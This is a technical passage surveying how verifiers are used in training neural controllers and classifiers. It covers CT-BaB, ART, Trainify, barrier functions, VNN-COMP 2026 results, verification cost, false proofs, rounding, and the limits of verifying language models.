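The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of training on counterexamples alone. Such training typically needs a specially designed starting point (Chang and colleagues used LQR), and the final network may be hard to verify even if it is correct. PGD-trained image classifiers have the second problem too. The tutorial recommends training on the verifier's bounds, as certified training does for images.

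Bounds over the whole of B are usually far too loose to prove the condition. Suppose a state x between −1 and 1 moves to 0.9x at each step, V is |x| and κ is 0.05. The condition holds everywhere, because 0.9|x| is never more than 0.95|x|. But if we bound the two sides separately over the whole range, the upper bound on the left side is 0.9 and the lower bound on the right side is 0, so the proof fails by 0.9.

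We can now split the range at the equilibrium. On the half from 0 to 1, V is simply x, so linear bounds are exact and give a difference of −0.05x between the two sides, which is never positive. IBP still fails by 0.9 on this half because it doesn't account for both sides depending on the same x. It succeeds on a narrow box such as 0.95 to 1 but fails on any box that touches the equilibrium and extends beyond it. A proof over a whole region therefore needs both splitting and bounds expressed in terms of the input. Yang and colleagues likewise adjusted their verifier to favour splits at the equilibrium.

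### CT-BaB, step by step

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, do this splitting during training. Their method, CT-BaB, measures the violation at a state x, whose next state is x′, as

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + overshoot(x′) }

The overshoot is the total amount by which x′ lies outside B. If V(x) is at least ρ, the first term is zero or negative, and the state needs no guarantee. Otherwise g is zero or negative only if V falls enough and x′ stays in B. The specification is that g is never positive anywhere in B. Training proceeds as follows:

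1. Cover B with a grid of boxes that don't overlap.
2. For each box, compute a certified upper bound on g, much as CROWN-IBP does. Also run ten steps of PGD inside the box to find a state where g is high.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and V to reduce the loss below.
4. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box whose bound is still positive. Try each dimension and keep the split that gives the lowest loss.
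5. When training ends, load the boxes into α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further until the proof is complete.

The loss is

average over boxes of [ max(0, bound on g + ε) + λ · max(0, g at the PGD point + ε) ] + region term

Here ε is a small safety margin. The PGD term, whose weight λ is only 0.0001, helps remove real counterexamples quickly, leaving the bound mainly to make the network provable. The region term applies when too few randomly sampled states have V below ρ, and it pushes V down at those samples. CT-BaB's region term, unlike Yang and colleagues', does not need a list of states chosen with the help of an LQR solution.

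A change in the weights can invalidate the proof for a box. Training still includes that box, however, because the boxes always cover the whole of B. In this respect, they serve the same purpose as a complete list of stored counterexamples.

For the quadrotor with full state information, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, the bounds proved the property on 95.6% of them, and α,β-CROWN examined another 154 million boxes to finish the proof. With output feedback, it examined 2.7 billion boxes. These counts are for very small controllers, with eight neurons in each hidden layer.

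### What CT-BaB gained

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' controllers. The size of a region is its volume in the space of states, so it is comparable only within a row:

| System | Inputs | Yang and colleagues: verification | Region | CT-BaB: verification without reused boxes | With reused boxes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 12 s | 1.8 s | 505 |
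| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 19 s | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 6.3 | 49 s | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

(The pendulum and path-tracking rows with two inputs use the larger of two torque limits.)

On the quadrotor with full state information, verification was 80 times faster and the certified region 16 times larger by volume. With output feedback, verification was 11 times faster and the region 164 times larger. The gain in width is much smaller than the gain in volume, since in eight dimensions a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide on average. The certified regions fill only about 1% of the quadrotor's box B with full state information and about 0.1% with output feedback.

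Reusing the boxes was essential for the largest system. Without them, α,β-CROWN hadn't finished after 12 hours. It needed less time than that for Yang and colleagues' controller, but the region there was much smaller.

Training took longer with CT-BaB in three of the five comparisons. For the quadrotor with full state information, it took 1.5 hours instead of eight minutes, which made the total time longer than Yang and colleagues' (1.51 hours against 1.24). With output feedback, training took two hours, but the total time fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. The tutorial says that certified training made a controller for the two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster to verify, a smaller speedup than Shi and colleagues report. The tutorial doesn't specify the setting, so the two results may not be comparable.

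None of the systems had more than eight inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which earlier work on the problem shares, and warn that verification may fail with too many dimensions. They suggest also splitting on the network's internal values, as verifiers for image classifiers do.

### Splitting boxes for the aircraft networks

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) split boxes during training before CT-BaB did. It handles specifications that relate a network's inputs directly to its outputs, with no equations of motion. Its specification loss measures how far the worst output inside the relaxation is from satisfying the specification. At each step, ART lowers this loss together with the ordinary training loss, then halves up to 200 of the boxes with the largest violations. If the specification loss reaches zero on every box, the network is proved to satisfy the specification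 without a separate verification step.

In a small example, a car's network scores two actions, "report" and "ignore", for a nearby object, and must score "report" higher for any object ahead that is stationary or approaching. Over the whole input region, interval bounds allow the score for "ignore" to exceed the score for "report" by up to 11.9. Halving the region along both dimensions reduces this bound to 9.1 in the worst quarter, without changing the weights. After 11 rounds of training and splitting, ART had proved the specification on all 76 resulting boxes.

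Lin and colleagues then trained the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 36 of which violated at least one specification. Accuracy again means agreement with the original networks on sampled inputs:

| Networks | Boxes split during training | Proved safe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 faulty | Yes | 100% | 96.1% |
| 36 faulty | No | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 already safe | Yes | 100% | 96.3% |
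| 9 already safe | No | 88.9% | 94.3% |

Training on bounds alone was enough for 42 of the 45 networks. Splitting was needed for the other three. It also raised accuracy by about two percentage points and added only 12 seconds to an average training time of 58 seconds.

Splitting mattered more on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has 500 specifications, each covering the region around one data point. The original network satisfied 328 of them and was 99.9% accurate. ART proved 481 with 96.8% accuracy, while the version without splitting proved 420 with 86.3% accuracy.

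Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the aircraft networks on counterexamples from a verifier, and the resulting networks violated the specifications in most cases. They conclude that counterexamples are a poor guide for training safe networks. That seems too strong, because SpecRepair later used counterexamples successfully in most of its repairs on the same family of networks. How training uses counterexamples probably matters as much as the counterexamples themselves.

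### One action for each box

Some controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training favours those that earn a higher total reward. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, makes such controllers easier to verify by giving the network the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the state, instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, so a verifier only has to run it once per box and does not need to bound its output.

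The dynamics then determine which boxes the machine can reach from each box. In one example, if a car in a valley has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02, its position one time step later must be between 0 and 0.22. Trainify calculates such limits for every state variable and draws an arrow from the current box to each box that overlaps them. This produces a finite graph that includes every transition the machine might make, along with some that are impossible.

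A model checker, a program that exhaustively examines such maps, then checks whether the specification holds. It can prove that the car never enters an unsafe state and that it eventually reaches the top of the hill, which is a property of a whole trajectory. If the check fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed and resumes training. Trainify doesn't test whether the failure is real, because an unnecessary split only adds rounds.

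Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify proved the property in all 16. For networks trained in the usual way, a separate verifier, Verisig 2.0, proved only eight. Verisig doesn't support the property in six of the other eight cases, so this comparison makes ordinary training look worse than it was. Simulations found violations in three of the 16 cases for the ordinary networks and in none for Trainify's.

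Restricting controllers to one action per box did little harm to performance. Trainify's controllers earned a higher average reward in four of ten comparisons, the same reward in four, and a lower reward in two. They were also less sensitive to small amounts of noise, since a slightly disturbed state often stays in the same box.

Verification time no longer depended much on the size of the network. For a car controller with two layers of 200 neurons, Trainify took 29 seconds to prove that the car reaches the hilltop, while Verisig took about an hour for the ordinary network. The number of boxes still limits the method to systems with few state variables. The proofs also rely on a numerical optimiser to calculate where each box can lead, and they are valid only if it doesn't underestimate that range.

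### Barrier functions

A car following a winding road never reaches an equilibrium, but it has to stay on the road. For systems like this, engineers use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on a set of states inside the safe region. From every state in the set, some permitted action must keep the next state in the set, so a machine that starts there can stay safe forever.

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, allow for disturbances of size up to w, such as gusts of wind. Their condition is

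h(next state without disturbance) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state) + L · w

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and L limits how fast h can change from one state to another. A disturbance can lower h by at most L · w, so h stays at or above zero. Once verified, the function can restrict any other controller to permitted actions. At each step, solving a small optimisation problem gives the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

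Training is circular because the condition applies only where h is zero or positive, and that set isn't known until training ends. Earlier methods enforced the condition on a region chosen in advance, which could be too demanding. Shakhesi and colleagues instead use a loss that depends on the current h. It penalises states in the current set that violate the condition. It also penalises states outside the set that satisfy the condition, which encourages training to expand the set to include them.

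They train h, a simple polynomial, together with a neural controller, but the verifier doesn't use the controller. For each box of states, it finds the best action at the centre and checks whether that action works throughout the box. If not, it splits the box. A centre where no action works is a counterexample, which the loop adds to the training samples. The verifier also stops splitting boxes below a certain size and returns their centres, so it can reject a valid h but never accept an invalid one.

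The loop took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and about 12 minutes for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The second problem is also effectively two-dimensional, because the safety requirement and the resulting h involve only the pole's angle and its rate of change, and these don't depend on the cart's position or speed. Both results show that counterexamples can be enough for small problems, but verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

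Checking the actions can be easier in continuous time. The tutorial by Li and colleagues considers systems whose motion depends linearly on the action. In these systems, the best action always lies at a corner of the permitted set, so a verifier needs to test only the corners at each state.

### When the equations are missing or approximate

All these guarantees apply to the equations, and a real machine may behave differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of problems, built from controllers trained with CT-BaB, that replace the equations for the two-dimensional quadrotor with a small ReLU network that approximates its motion. Verifiers that can't handle sines and cosines can then work on these problems, but a proof covers the approximation and not the original equations.

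*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) tries to close this gap for systems with unknown dynamics. One network learns the dynamics from samples, and another learns the controller and V. The method assumes a limit on how much the real dynamics can differ from the learned ones between samples, and requires V to decrease by enough to allow for that difference. The guarantee then extends to the real system if the assumed limit is correct.

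In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin train a network to score how appropriate each of eight actions would be for a robot in a room with people and animals. The network has 28 inputs, such as the distance to the nearest animal. The training data are 11,050 examples with average scores from human judges, and the method uses no equations of motion. The specifications are logical rules that the scores must obey for every possible input.

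Without equations, the correct output for a counterexample is again unclear. Zavatteri and colleagues choose the permitted output closest to the network's own. If the network outputs 10 for the input −3, but the rule requires an output of at most 0, they add the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. They also add nearby points that obey the rule, so that the correction has more weight in the next round of training. They applied the method to two rules and five small networks. They acknowledge that the loop might never end.

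## What verification costs and where verifiers fail

Even a loop that is certain to end can take too long to be useful, because every round includes calls to a verifier. If the verifier checks every training example in every round, the time it needs is roughly

number of examples × number of rounds × seconds per call

The aircraft networks need few specifications because each one covers a whole region of encounters. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample on these networks in less than half a second and completed a proof in about two seconds. Verifying one specification in each of ten rounds would therefore take about 20 seconds.

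In an image classifier, each training image has its own specification. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a network trained with MTL-IBP at radius 2/255. Each call had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 658 calls reached it. These timeouts alone add up to 658,000 seconds, or about 66 seconds per image when averaged over the whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at the same rate one round would take

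50,000 × 66 seconds ≈ 38 days

on one machine. De Palma trained for 160 passes at this radius, and checking every image in every pass would take almost 17 years.

PGD needs one gradient calculation per step, so training with k PGD steps takes about k + 1 times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. IBP-R, which also attacks its training images with PGD, trained on CIFAR-10 at the same radius in 2.6 hours, or 0.19 seconds per image for the entire run. The networks and hardware differed, but one round of complete verification would take about 350 times as long as all of IBP-R's training.

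A limit of ten seconds per call would shorten a round to at most six days, but more calls would end without an answer. Networks trained only with PGD would take even longer to verify, because the verifier runs out of time on most of their images. Complete verifiers have therefore supplied training examples mainly for small networks, or for a few images at a time. Certified training avoids the problem by computing one quick bound per image, and CT-BaB leaves most of its complete verification until training has ended.

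Verifiers can also save time by searching in a better order. Branch and bound usually takes subproblems in the order in which it created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a program that starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. Oliva ranks them by how many splits have already tightened the bounds and by how far the lower limit on the margin is below zero. In the paper's example, two subproblems have limits of −2 and −1.8. Oliva splits the first, finds a counterexample there and avoids two calls that the usual order would have needed. In tests on 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest where a counterexample existed, so Oliva should help most in a loop's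 early rounds. In the last round, the verifier has to deal with every subproblem, whatever the order.

### Which networks verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won by solving 94% of them. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92% and gave no incorrect answers. The table shows the best result on a selection of the problem sets:

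| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
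| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

(For the transformers, the table leaves out 200 proofs reported by a tool called ACT, because no other tool came close to confirming them.)

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, partly because some of the problems allow changes to only a single pixel. More than a third of the transformer problems remained unsolved, although these networks are about 2,000 times smaller. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but no proofs.

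Kaulen also proposed a set of 60 problems from certifiably trained networks, arguing that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training. Better training has little practical value if nobody can verify its guarantees in a reasonable time. The problems come from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three for each of two designs. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 calls timed out, using about 35 days of computing. Kaulen then chose ten images per network: two that had taken less than 10 seconds, two up to 100 seconds, three up to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out.

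In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems, Vibecheck solved 33, and the next best tool solved 20. Twenty-one problems remained unsolved by any tool.

### When the verifier runs out of time

When the verifier times out, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample to train on. The program can skip the image and give up the guarantee for it, allow more time, or continue training, since the new weights may be easier to verify. Training on bounds is less affected by this problem, because a bound that is too loose for a proof still has a gradient.

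PGD could often have found the counterexamples that verifiers find in time. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, runs PGD and then tries once to find a proof with fast bounds. On Kaulen's 60 problems, it found the same 11 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN completed 27 proofs. Vibecheck found one counterexample that both missed.

Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. These totals overstate how well PGD does, because 662 counterexamples in each total come from one set of text classifiers, on which SuperSimple found every counterexample. Without that set, the totals are 345 and 520. SuperSimple found none of the 36 counterexamples for the binarized traffic-sign networks, whose gradients make attacks unreliable, and none of the 45 that α,β-CROWN found in networks designed to hide them. On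 ordinary image classifiers, though, a complete verifier mainly adds proofs rather than more counterexamples.

Timeouts can also change which network appears more robust. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen's standard network had 66.0% certified accuracy and a wider version had 60.3%. But the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. If all those images were robust, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would be ahead.

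### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Successive rounds of training often produce similar networks, so starting every proof from scratch seems wasteful. Whether an earlier result remains valid depends on what the verifier saved.

The splits are safe to reuse because every ReLU is either active or inactive whatever the weights are. The leaves of the old search tree therefore still cover every case, and the verifier only has to compute new bounds for them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses saved leaves this way across similar queries, an idea taken from an earlier tool called IVAN. In its example, two splits produce a tree of five subproblems, three of which are leaves, so starting from the leaves saves two of the five bound calculations. In any tree that splits problems in two, slightly more than half of the subproblems are leaves, so this saving alone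 can't quite double the speed. The saving can be smaller after retraining, since the new network might need different splits or none at all.

Saved conclusions are easier to invalidate. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. A SAT solver then uses them to discard parts of later searches, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their soundness proof applies only when the network is unchanged and the new query is at least as narrow as the old one. Spiegelman and colleagues' repeated searches around one image would qualify, because each query excludes a little more of the same region.

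A conflict may no longer hold after retraining, as the toy network shows. Its hidden units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which can't both be positive, so a verifier could save that combination as a conflict. If training changes the units to ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1), both are positive for every x between −0.1 and 0.1. A verifier that still applied the old conflict would skip these inputs and could miss a counterexample among them.

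A third approach saves templates. A template is a box of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right answer. If the values for a new query all lie inside the box, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip those layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate the speedup as

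1 / (1 + overhead − ρ · (L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of queries that fit inside it, and the overhead is the cost of making and checking templates relative to ordinary verification. With seven layers, a template at layer 2, half the queries fitting and no overhead, verification is about 1.6 times faster. If no queries fit and the overhead is 10%, it is 9% slower.

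When Das and colleagues verified robustness to changes in a few pixels, an existing method of placing templates made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. The share of queries that fitted the templates varied greatly with the training method, from 87% on one MNIST network trained for certified robustness to altered patches to 0.5% on a PGD-trained network. The program by Das and colleagues, which tests 200 sample queries per image and uses templates only if they seem worthwhile, was on average 1.13 times faster than the existing method.

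All these queries were on fixed networks. After retraining, a template is valid only if the layers after it are unchanged. COLT freezes the early layers and trains the later ones, so it would invalidate every template at the frozen layers.

### False proofs

A false proof does the most damage in a loop because it stops the search while the network still violates the specification, and the finished network then has a false guarantee. Verifiers are complicated programs, so even a sound method can have an unsound implementation.

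Zhou and colleagues used their 206 hidden counterexamples to test four verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported vulnerable inputs as proven robust on two networks that use average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. The fault was in a shared package for computing bounds. The package's calculation was correct only when the averaging window moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong when successive windows overlapped. The package's developers have since fixed it. Because the two tools shared this code, their agreement was not independent evidence that the proofs were correct.

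The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, reported false proofs of robustness for 19 of 20 vulnerable inputs on vision transformers and for all ten on one network with smooth activation functions. Its developers suspect that its connection to an outside optimisation program caused the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. No verifier reported a false proof for the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, the kinds used in most research on robust training.

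ACT reported 200 proofs on the transformer set in the 2026 competition, while the next best tool completed 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but they are hard to accept without confirmation. The organisers penalise a false proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample, and counterexamples would be difficult to find here because the set excludes images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. Marabou reported a proof for every problem in the 2023 version of the set, and those results turned out to be unsound.

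Planted counterexamples can expose false proofs, but testers also need difficult problems that are known to be safe. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks whose robustness follows from a short argument. One design uses the difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c

This difference can never be negative, because both terms depend on the same s and the first is always at least as large. But if s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.5 and c is 0, IBP bounds the terms separately and gets a lower limit of −1. Troxell and colleagues can combine many such pairs to make a problem as hard as they like without changing the answer. Another design begins with layers that turn every permitted input into the same fixed values, so the output is the same for all of them, however large the rest of the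 network is.

Tests on five leading verifiers revealed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. Networks known to be safe can also reveal false alarms, where a verifier reports a counterexample although none exists. In training, a false alarm is less serious than a false proof, because running the network once on the reported input exposes it. Without this check, the program wastes a round on an input that the network already handles correctly. If the verifier keeps returning the same input, the loop can stall, because retraining has nothing to correct.

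### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Rounding causes some disagreements between a verifier and a network. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

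Rounding errors matter when the margin is close to zero. A proof that the exact margin is above zero doesn't guarantee that a deployed network that rounds its calculations gives the right answer. Rounding can also affect the verifier's calculations, unless the verifier rounds every bound in the safe direction. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

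Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were outside the permitted range by no more than a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* points out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original specification while another returned an input just outside the range, and the rules could count both as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. The paper acknowledges that borderline cases still depend on how the software performs the calculation.

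Training can avoid most borderline cases by requiring a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. Proofs that a separate, simpler program can check would help with bugs in the verifier. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually.

### What a correct proof leaves out

A correct proof can still cover much less than a user expects. In one of the competition's problem sets, an indoor robot's classifier must recognise an object despite camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but a real robot's camera moves much further.

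A proof that a network resists one kind of change doesn't show that it resists another. SABR and TAPS train networks to resist small changes to every pixel. When Das and colleagues allowed large changes to a few pixels instead, their fast verifiers could prove robustness for far fewer queries on these networks than on others, and they left these networks out of the main experiments. The networks may still have been robust to the large changes, but training them to resist small ones had not made that easy to prove.

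Robustness around the training images also doesn't guarantee robustness around new ones. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input, and the verifier has proved it robust within 0.1 of two training points, 0 and 1. The proofs cover the ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, but they don't rule out a failure at 0.5, or even at 0.11. A flexible network could meet every specification in the loop and be fragile everywhere else.

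Certified accuracy on a test set is only a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on new images. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 66%, sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way. The estimate applies only if future images resemble the test set. A user could also run the verifier on each new image, but without the correct label, the verifier can prove only that the prediction is stable, not that it is right.

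### Why language models are harder

Verified transformers are tiny compared with language models. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters. A language model with a billion parameters would be more than 10,000 times larger. The vision transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the specification requires robustness only to perturbations of at most 1/255. Their designers also replaced a standard type of normalisation with one that is easier to verify.

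Some of the competition's image-generating networks are much bigger, with up to 68 million parameters. This set includes vision transformers, and the best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems. But only five input values vary, each within a small range, and the specification only limits the apparent distance to a car in the generated picture.

Attention, the part of a transformer that relates words or image patches to one another, is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on GPT models in a project called ZonoGPT, but the 2026 competition included no models that generate text.

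Its one set of text problems, safeNLP, leaves most of the language model out of the verification. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units sorts the list into one of two classes. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasings, then drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists of numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the correct label.

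The best tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 specifications and finding counterexamples to the other 662. That means 61% of the specifications failed, even though adversarial training had already used PGD inside such boxes in embedding space. A verifier could supply these counterexamples for another round of training, but a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, just as a latent adversarial example may not correspond to any input. A proof is also limited, because a new phrasing can fall outside the box and the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings.

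A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a word in a text can only be replaced by another word, so PGD can't follow the gradient directly from one permitted input to the next. The number of combinations also grows quickly with sentence length. If each of 20 words has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. IBP can cover them all by drawing a box around the numerical representations of each word's alternatives, and researchers have used it against symbol substitutions since 2019. But someone still has to list the substitutes, and a substitute that is harmless in one sentence may change the meaning of another.

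The hardest part is specifying what the model should do. A classifier's margin is a simple formula, but no such formula exists for whether a long answer is honest or helps someone commit a crime. A second model could score the answers, and a verifier could in principle prove that the score always stays above a threshold, but this wouldn't prove that the scores are correct. Without a specification and a verifier that can handle the model, developers can still search for prompts that produce bad answers and train on them, but this is adversarial training and doesn't produce a proof. Verification is more practical for a small filter that screens a language model's inputs, which is the use safeNLP's designers suggest.
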